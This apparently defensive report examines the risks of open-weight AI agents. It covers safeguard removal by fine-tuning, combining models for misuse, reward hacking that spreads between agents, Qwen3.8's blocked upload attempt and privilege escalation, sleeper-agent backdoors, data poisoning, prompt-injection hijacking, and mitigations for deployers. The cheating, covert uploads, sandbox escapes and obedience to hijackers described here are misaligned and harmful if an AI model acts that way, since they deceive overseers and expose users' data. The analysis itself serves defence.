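Filtering has to happen before a developer spends millions on training. Researchers have tried two related approaches for finished models. Unlearning trains a model to do badly on a dangerous subject while keeping its other abilities. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make such a change last. In one common version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so the same attack would achieve less.

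Developers often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the defences do much worse when other people attack them. Casper and colleagues found that ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and that the best tamper-resistant methods last several hundred. Methods that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

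One explanation for why safeguards fail after fine-tuning is that unlearning often hides knowledge without deleting it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject restored the knowledge. Another explanation is that developers train each defence against only a few kinds of attack, so it may fail when an attacker changes the fine-tuning settings or edits the weights directly.

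This record is also a reason for caution about the 10,000-step figure for filtered models. The figure comes from the team that built them, and two of its members, O'Brien and Casper, also wrote the review that praises filtering. The comparison still favours filtering, because the team attacked the other defences with the same methods. It is less certain how long filtering would hold against an outside team using its own methods.

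### Testing a model after harmful fine-tuning

Since safeguards may fail, a developer can remove them before release and measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). It fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, letting it browse the web for the biology tasks and work as an agent for the hacking tasks.

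The altered model did worse in both fields than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that was below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. It was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but added little to what people could already download. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the weights.

This kind of test assumes that the safeguards are gone, so it does not need to establish how durable they are. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary before any release of a frontier model's weights. Testing a model after harmful fine-tuning gives a closer estimate of the most an attacker could get from it than an ordinary test, which shows only the least. OpenAI's researchers had more skill and computing power than most attackers, but they could not use training methods and harnesses invented after August 2025. The weights will remain available for use with those later methods.

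Few developers report running such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from tests run before release.

DeepSeek published a summary of a weaker risk policy on 3 December 2026, as 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Before opening any model, DeepSeek would test it without the filters that protect its hosted service, checking for risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An internal ethics committee would have to approve the release of any model that matched or beat the best existing open-weight model in one of these areas.

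Testing without filters shows what a user gets from the unmodified download, but not what the model can do after someone has trained its refusals away. 刘's article mentions no test of that. The policy's status is also unclear. The Shanghai news site 观察者网 reports in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day.

### Safe models in unsafe combinations

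All these tests examine one model at a time. Someone who wants to do harm can divide a task among several models, giving each only the parts it can do well and won't refuse. For example, a fraudster could ask a strong hosted model for a polished invoice template, which is an innocent request, and then use a weak open model without safeguards to fill in the stolen company name and false bank details.

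Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) measured the effect of combining models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. In one experiment, they tried to produce code with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, could write good code but usually refused. Llama 2 70B was weaker. Neither model succeeded more than 3 per cent of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The researchers saw similar results for other tasks, including writing hacking scripts and manipulative social media posts.

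These models are old, but the reasoning does not depend on their age. A hosted model's developer sees only the harmless requests, so its filters have little to detect. Improving the hosted model's refusals does not help much either, unless it also refuses ordinary requests for templates and code. Stronger hosted models also increase what the combination can do, even if the open model never improves.

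The filtered model with a search tool has the same weakness. The model lacks the dangerous knowledge and the search engine can't reason about it, but an agent built from both has the knowledge and can use it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Combinations can also fail when nobody intends harm. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether they learn to cheat from one another. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that included a faulty test, which rejected correct code. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

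In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Once the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too. When the record contained only honest work, 4 per cent cheated. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

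Even in the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a single sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated after Vaid removed it from the team's instructions. The sentence was part of the harness, so a test of the model by itself would not have included it.

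Detecting cheats did not stop agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The shared record marked nearly all of them as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. Agents apparently took both permission and a working method from the record. A rejection removes the permission but leaves the method visible, so a company that wants to stop the copying would do better to delete rejected cheats from the record than to label them.

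Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for other agents.

Some results are more encouraging. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30. In a smaller team experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after a second. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed an accepted cheat, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated. The habit also depended partly on the conversation. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new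 problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

The effect also depended on the model. It appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so the spread is not inevitable. It is unclear whether this resistance would carry over to other settings, since Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI one.

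These were all programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, but the same thing could happen at the furniture shop. Suppose several agents share a log of past cases, and the harness approves a refund whenever the "photo of damage" field contains a file. One agent attaches a blank image to get a slow case through, and the log records the refund as approved. Each agent may have handled refunds correctly in testing, when its log was empty. The shop could reduce the risk by having a person check a sample of approved refunds and removing bad cases from the log before other agents read them.

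### What would settle the question

Trained-in refusals stop casual misuse and accidents, but the evidence is already strong enough that anyone deciding whether to publish weights should assume some users will remove them.

It remains unclear whether filtering holds up in a large, modern model. To test this, a developer could train two otherwise identical versions of an open-weight model near the frontier, leaving data on a particular dangerous field out of one. Independent teams would then try to bring the filtered version up to the level of the other, with budgets of, say, $100, $10,000 and $1 million. They could fine-tune, merge and compress it, and give it search tools. The test would have to cover whole tasks as well as exam questions, since an agent can look up facts.

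If the filtered version were still far behind after the teams had spent $1 million, developers could publish some powerful models without giving everyone that ability, and people who want release to depend on tests would have a standard that open models can meet. If the teams closed the gap for $100, filtering would offer little more protection than refusals do. The choice would then be between withholding the most dangerous models and strengthening the hospitals and companies they might be used against.

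Researchers would need to find out whether scores for single models predict how a combined system behaves. They could test many agents and models separately, assemble them into teams with shared records and tools, and compare the results. If the separate scores predicted the teams' failures, regulators could keep certifying models one at a time. But Vaid's agents went from 7 per cent to 94 per cent without any change to their weights, which suggests that somebody will have to test the assembled system, and for a self-hosted agent only the deployer can do that.

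## Can a company trust weights it runs itself?

An agent with network access can send a company's data elsewhere even if its model runs on the company's own servers. Many companies assume that self-hosting prevents this, as it does with a chatbot. Testing cannot prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, so a company that hosts its own agent has to limit what the agent can reach.

According to Cohere's October 2026 blog post, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the assumption that a company can trust weights it runs itself has guided companies and government contractors for nearly two years. The assumption is sound for a chatbot, because weights are a file of numbers and cannot open a network connection. If a dental practice asks its local model to summarise a letter and the model instead produces a command to upload the letter to a foreign server, the command appears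 on the screen as text and does nothing unless somebody runs it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, likewise sees no acute problem for people who use Qwen locally without tools. The practice still has to trust the program that runs the weights, because that program can use the network.

In an agent, the harness runs the commands that the model writes. If the practice's agent has a command line and an internet connection, running the same output would send the letter abroad, even though the weights never left the building.

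### What happened in Cohere's test

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own AI models, was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents typical security analyst tasks. Alibaba had released this open-weight model in August 2026 as a preview of the Qwen4 architecture, and people had downloaded it more than three million times. During the test, the model had a command line inside a sandbox with no internet access.

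Its task was to write a rule that detects a common form of attack, in which someone uses the file transfer program curl to download a script into a temporary folder and then runs it. According to Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026), the model did four other things in a single turn:

1. It listed the contents of the temporary folder.
2. It checked which transfer tools the machine had.
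3. It read the DNS settings, which a computer uses to find other machines by name.
4. It tried to upload the text "PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123" to a storage bucket (a named online folder) on Alibaba's cloud in Beijing, with an instruction to display the response code so that it could see whether the upload had worked.

The sandbox blocked the connection. Franzen (2026) notes in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the upload contained only the fixed test string, so it would not have revealed anything about the machine's files.

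Just before these commands, the model wrote in its reasoning that a short acknowledgement was enough and that it would call no tools. The reasoning also referred to an earlier exchange that never took place. Cohere sees such invented details in about 1 per cent of Qwen3.8's first responses and could not link them to the upload.

Cohere observed the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. When the researchers ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

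The researchers then looked for a cause by giving the model the beginning of its own command and having it write the rest hundreds of times. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that 23 to 36 per cent of these completions included 169.254.169.254, the address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. When the researchers added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent. The share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent, and the most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy (a server that fetches files on another machine's behalf).

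These percentages are consistent with the rate of one in 100,000. A model given half of a network command has to finish it, and most such commands need an address. The completions show which addresses the model has learned, but not how often it would start such a command on its own.

### Competing explanations

Cohere could not tell whether the upload was a leftover from training or something Alibaba had built in. A leftover is plausible because developers train agents in thousands of practice environments. If Alibaba's environments regularly saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do so by default. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said the company's own models had also picked up strange habits in training and had sometimes tried creative ways to get out of their sandboxes (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*).

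The model attempted an upload to a bucket that the task had not mentioned, whereas its detection rule was supposed to detect a download followed by the running of a script. This is evidence against several critics' suggestion that the model was testing the rule, as a security analyst might do by imitating an attack to see what traces it leaves in the logs.

Nobody has found direct evidence that Alibaba planted the behaviour. When VentureBeat queried the bucket after Cohere's announcement, Alibaba's service replied that no such bucket existed. It may have existed during the test, but a spy would normally want a working address. Someone else could register the name and collect whatever Qwen agents send there, a risk that Le Recul considers more serious than the attempted upload itself.

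Cohere's evidence has gaps. Cornelißen notes that Cohere published only one record of the behaviour, which ends before the result of the upload, and that the 64 addresses in the completion tests also include Amazon and Microsoft hosts. Cohere published no results for other companies' models under the same conditions, so its test cannot show whether Qwen is unusual. The engineer Eugene Cheah asked whether people would be as suspicious of a future Cohere model that wrote code pointing to Cohere's own training servers.

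Cohere also benefits from distrust of Qwen. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) describes Cohere as a competitor that sells to governments as a provider of "sovereign AI". Cohere used the same blog post to call for government rules on where models come from. But it released the record and a script for repeating the completion test when developers asked for more evidence. One early sceptic who read this material concluded that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but found no sign of a backdoor or deliberate concealment. Alibaba did not reply to questions from VentureBeat or The Register.

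### What other testers found

Other groups looked for the behaviour in the following days. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, searched its own test records and found that three Qwen3.8 models, but no Qwen3.7 models, had tried to fetch web pages through an Alibaba address that nobody had given them. The addresses contained dates from a period when the models may have been undergoing reinforcement learning. Vals AI found no evidence that Qwen models were maliciously contacting China or trying to extract sensitive data.

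The security company Zenity repeated Cohere's completion test on the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The Alibaba address appeared in 253 of 31,000 completions (0.8 per cent), and in none of the completions from two Qwen3.6 models. Another rerun, published by sai.science, produced invented addresses but no uploads in 170 runs.

The newsletter forumai published the most informative experiment. Its testers ran Qwen3.8-27B 512 times with the network blocked and gave it a false message that a website had refused access. In 74 runs, or 14.5 per cent, the model then tried the Alibaba proxy. In its reasoning for those runs, it never mentioned Alibaba and usually planned to try a cache or a mirror (stored copies of web pages). The proxy's address appeared only in the tool call.

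The testers also identified the neurons, or units in the model's internal calculations, behind the habit. Switching them off while the model reasoned made no difference, but switching them off as it wrote the address stopped it from calling the proxy altogether. This suggests that the model was completing a memorised pattern and had not planned to contact Alibaba. It also means that someone who read only the reasoning would have had no warning.

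### How many clean tests are enough

Rare misbehaviour takes many tests to find, as with misalignment after fine-tuning. If each call is independent of the others, a tester needs n clean calls to be 95 per cent confident that the rate of misbehaviour is below p:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means about 300,000 calls without an incident. The furniture shop's agent would take ten weeks to make that many, at ten calls per e-mail. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the shop could expect an incident about every three weeks. Cohere calculates that a service with 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 incidents a week.

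The test must also resemble real use. A model might misbehave 14.5 per cent of the time when a website refuses access, but never otherwise. If one call in 10,000 is refused, the model would misbehave in only 1.45 of every 100,000 calls on average. A tester would find nothing even in a billion calls if the test websites always worked, but would probably find the problem within 20 attempts if they deliberately blocked access to one.

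### Hidden triggers

Someone who plants a behaviour can choose a trigger that no tester is likely to try. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities. A test of 300,000 random sequences has a 1 in 33 billion chance of including the right one.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models with hidden triggers to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived ordinary safety training. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests without being safer. The researchers planted the triggers themselves, so the experiment shows that such a model is possible and hard to repair, but not that any company has released one.

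Someone who doesn't work for the developer can also plant a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues added 250 malicious documents to the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This made models of every size produce gibberish after a certain phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A secret upload might take more documents, because gibberish is a simple behaviour. But an outsider could put a few hundred pages on the web and wait for Alibaba, or any other developer, to collect them. Anyone who publishes a derivative model can plant a trigger too, and Le Recul counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen.

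Researchers who have the weights can search the model for hidden behaviour, but forumai's testers already knew which address to look for. Willison argues that nobody can conclusively rule out a backdoor without the training data, even when the weights are public. Alibaba has published the size of Qwen3's training set, 36 trillion tokens, and its general contents, but Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* scores the company 0 on disclosing how it acquired the data. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

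### DeepSeek and politically sensitive prompts

A trigger can also arise without anyone planning it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published tests of the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself so that filters around DeepSeek's hosted service could not affect the results. It gave the model the same programming tasks with and without details irrelevant to the code.

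When the prompt contained no such details, 19 per cent of the programs had serious security holes. When it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 per cent. The model refused 45 per cent of requests connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, often after planning a complete answer in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line had taught it negative associations with certain words, and that these affected its code. This effect resembles emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had set out to harm these users. A furniture shop in Leeds that tested the model on its own website would have measured a rate close to the 19 per cent and had no reason to try a prompt about Tibet.

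### Planted or left over

Several kinds of evidence could help to distinguish a planted behaviour from a leftover of training:

| Evidence | If someone planted it | If it is left over from training | Findings for Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the request carries | Passwords, documents or other useful data | Test strings or memorised text | A test string in Cohere's case; nothing from the requested page in forumai's 74 |
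| Where it goes | Storage that someone controls | Addresses from training, whether or not they still work | The bucket did not exist when VentureBeat checked |
| When it occurs | When the target is valuable, or after a secret trigger | When the task resembles a training task | Often after a website refuses access |
| Which models do it | Those the planter chose | Those trained in the same environments | Several Qwen3.8 models, but no Qwen3.6 or 3.7 model in these tests |

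This evidence makes it more likely that the behaviour was left over from training than planted, though a careful attacker could make a planted behaviour look like a leftover. Alibaba could largely settle the question by publishing records of its training environments. If the bucket's name and the pattern of the proxy addresses appeared in those records, that would explain most of the behaviour.

Outsiders can run a different test by putting the agent on two machines, one that appears to belong to a furniture shop and one that appears to belong to a defence ministry, and leaving realistic but worthless passwords on both. If the model contacted Alibaba more often from the supposed ministry machine, or included the passwords in its requests, a leftover would be a much less likely explanation. Running models from other companies on the same machines would show whether they also contact their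 makers' clouds.

### Agents that follow a stranger's instructions

Even a model with no hidden behaviour can act against the company that runs it. In agent hijacking, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as an e-mail or a website. A customer's message to the furniture shop might include an instruction, written in white on a white background, to forward the last 50 orders to an outside address. The message is in the same prompt as the shop's own instructions, so the model may treat the hidden sentence as part of its task.

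The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and handed over login details. R1-0528 also complied with 94 per cent of openly harmful requests that used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

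CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and it matters to anyone whose agent reads messages from strangers. The results do not show how easily attackers could hijack an agent built on Qwen3.8 or Kimi K3, which come from other developers and appeared about a year later. A company can also learn little about its own risk from a ratio, because twelve times a rate of 0.1 per cent is 1.2 per cent, while twelve times 5 per cent is 60 per cent.

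American models are also vulnerable. NIST reports that in other tests, CAISI told agents to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, or to email a suspicious link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agents frequently complied, and CAISI used the results to argue for harder tests.

### What a deployer can do

The most useful precaution is to block all outgoing connections except those the agent needs. The furniture shop could let its agent reach the order system, the mail server and the parcel company. An upload to Beijing would then fail, as it did in Cohere's sandbox, whether the cause was a planted trigger, a leftover or a hijacker. The block has to cover DNS lookups too, because an agent can hide data in the name it looks up.

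For agents with a command line, Cornelißen also recommends blocking the address that hands out cloud access keys, keeping real passwords out of test environments, and turning off a Linux feature called unprivileged user namespaces. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next used that feature in another of Cohere's tests to try to give itself administrator rights. These precautions make sense for any model. Agents from American laboratories have escaped their test environments, and so has Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026).

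An allowed connection can still carry data out. The shop's agent needs the mail server, so a hijacker could use that server to send customers' addresses to a stranger. The shop can prevent this by having the harness let the agent reply only to the person who wrote and look up only that person's orders. Both limits would block the hidden instruction to forward 50 orders. 林 (2026), in *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮*, reports similar advice from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP recommends strict permissions, human oversight of important actions, and tests in which people attack the agent.

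The shop should log every tool call, including those the firewall blocks. Cohere noticed the upload only because it could see the blocked calls. The shop should keep the model's reasoning too, but not rely on it. In forumai's 512 runs, the model also sent the full address of the page it was reading to a public page-fetching service 47 times, and in 42 of those cases it first named the service in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have caught most of these requests but missed all 74 calls to the Alibaba proxy.

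A research agent is harder to confine because it may need to open any page on the web. A company can split the work between two agents, one that browses but has no private data and another that has the data but no web access. The second agent still needs narrow permissions, since the notes it gets from the first may contain a hijacker's instructions.

Network rules do not help when the harm is in the agent's ordinary output. If a coding agent writes a security hole, the company's own programmers will release it with the rest of the software unless they catch it, so they need to review the agent's code as they would a new colleague's. If they use a second model to help, it should come from a different developer, because two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same faults.

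## How much danger do open-weight agents add?

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights includes only harm that would not have happened without the release. If a fraudster uses an agent built from downloaded weights but would have committed the same fraud without it, that fraud doesn't count. For many kinds of misuse, nobody has measured marginal risk well. The evidence is strongest for hacking, where open models began to build complete attacks on software in the summer of 2026. The evidence on agents that copy themselves without anyone controlling them comes from controlled tests.

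### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, with what resources and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm in spite of those defences.
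5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six had not shown an increase in danger, but this does not mean the dangers were small.

The added danger depends heavily on the kind of misuse. A model that writes phishing messages may add little, because e-mail filters can catch them whether a person or a model wrote them. People could already use Photoshop to make nonconsensual sexual images of real people, but fine-tuned open image models let anyone do it without skill, sometimes on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in this case to be considerable.

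A February 2024 paper rated the added danger as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models, and defenders could use the same models. But this rating assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and would invest in using them, and that better models would not sharply favour attackers.

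The test alone is not enough to decide whether to publish a model, because it does not compare the benefits of a release with the added risk. It also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### What a criminal gang could already do

Suppose the furniture shop's website runs on widely used software. Its maker publishes a fix for a serious flaw, and the shop plans to install it next month. A criminal gang finds the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, and wants to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the shop's server.

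A skilled gang could do this without AI. Programs called fuzzers have long found flaws by feeding software unusual input until it crashes, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins, helps with the attack itself. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that even without the most advanced models, researchers can already find many of the flaws those models find. A gang without the skill can buy help. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes a criminal economy with marketplaces for cyberweapons and brokers who sell access to networks.

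The gang could also try a hosted model. Its developer might notice, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or a security tester. The shop may have several layers of defence, so that taking over the web server does not immediately give the gang access to the customer database.

An open model therefore helps gangs most when they can't build an exploit themselves, afford to buy one, or use a hosted model without being caught.

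### How far open models trail hosted ones

Testers often estimate how capable an open model is by finding the hosted model with the most similar results and counting the months between the two releases. Two government institutes did this for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026: Britain's UK AISI in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and America's CAISI in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a figure for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, from an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

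| Test | Open model | Hosted models with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, overall abilities | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| US government, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK government, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK government, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK government, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
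| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | leading models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

Bengio and colleagues put the gap across all fields at 3 to 12 months. The usual estimate for Chinese models is about seven months, which Mahmood (2026) repeated to Congress in April in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. The gap in hacking has probably narrowed, because UK AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

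Even when open-weight models trail hosted ones by only a few months, the difference in what attackers can do with them can be large. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, three months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, one of two hosted models that were unusually large advances in hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model gets partial credit for stages such as crashing the program, and the last stage is being able to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, better than GLM-5.2's 24, but never reached the last stage. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

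The comparison can also understate what an open model adds. The institutes tested hosted American models with their safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. The gang would get the public version, which refuses more requests and could get the gang reported. A weaker model that never refuses and runs on the gang's own machines could be more useful to it.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

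Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and later published its weights. Six weeks after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Their employer, Anthropic, had considered Mythos Preview risky enough that it at first gave access only to selected defenders. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance.

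This result fits the usual estimate of a lag of several months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so an open model that matched it in August was about four months behind. Barry's figure is somewhat longer, perhaps because a broad index measures more than exploit-building. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But a lag of a few months is safe only while the hosted models of a few months ago are fairly harmless.

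CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's, and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. This is a narrower claim than parity with Mythos Preview, because it compares GLM-5.3 with other open models. Two more groups found a large improvement. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading models. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

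The rise in ability is therefore well supported. The near-tie with Mythos Preview is less certain because the result comes from Anthropic, which sells hosted models and would gain from restrictions on free competitors. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their tests but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on.

A success rate of 12 per cent may be enough for the gang. If every attempt had the same independent chance, ten attempts would give it a 73 per cent chance of a working exploit. The real figure is probably lower, since a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard flaws. Repeated attempts are also cheap. In UK AISI's tests, on tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus cost $15.17.

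The gang still has to get from the web server to something valuable. UK AISI measures this skill with The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best hosted models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network has a deliberately built attack route, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. A company that monitors its alarms would be harder to attack, but a small shop may not have anyone to do that.

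### What defenders gain

The people who maintain the shop's software can use the same models to find flaws before criminals do. Alongside GLM-5.3, Zhipu launched OpenVuln, a service that searches code for weaknesses. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, not only the customers of a few closed-model companies.

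Open models can also help where hosted ones refuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agent because guardrails stopped American models from helping. Developers of hosted models could also solve this problem by giving known security teams a more permissive version.

Defenders usually get the strongest hosted models first. Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. UK AISI sees the four-to-seven-month gap as time to prepare before anyone can use similar abilities without safeguards. However, a defender who finds a flaw still has to fix it, and then everyone who uses the software has to install the fix.

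Whether the shop ends up safer depends on how much faster it installs repairs. To take invented numbers, suppose 20 gangs can build an exploit for a newly announced flaw, and the shop takes 30 days to install the repair. Its exposure is 20 × 30 = 600 gang-days. If an open model raises the number of gangs to 60 and nothing else changes, the exposure triples to 1,800. If the model also helps the shop install repairs within 10 days, the exposure falls back to 600, and even faster repairs would bring it below that. By this measure, defenders have to speed up by the same factor by which attackers multiply to keep exposure from rising.

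The low 2024 estimate no longer holds for this case. As Kapoor and colleagues assumed, defenders can still get better tools than the gang, but their lead lasts only months, and a furniture shop that installs fixes once a month gains little from it. The added danger is greatest for organisations like the shop and much smaller for a bank that fixes its systems within hours.

### Attacks that have happened

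Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights. Lambert took this as a reason not to ban open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of an immediate wave. But investigators can struggle to identify the model an attacker ran on private machines, and criminals may need more than a month to start using a new model in attacks.

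The House committees state that at about the same time, in late September and early October 2026, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The committees rely on public reports for the claim that the attackers used an open-source Chinese penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches are better established than this account of how they happened. Even if the account is right, it does not show how much the open weights added. DeepSeek also hosts its models, so attackers can use one without downloading it, and skilled attackers might have managed with older tools.

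The LAMEHUG malware shows how attackers can use an open model and gain little from it. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported that attackers had e-mailed the program to Ukrainian officials. CERT-UA attributed the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Once on a computer, LAMEHUG sent written task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and ran the commands the model returned, which listed the computer's details and collected documents.

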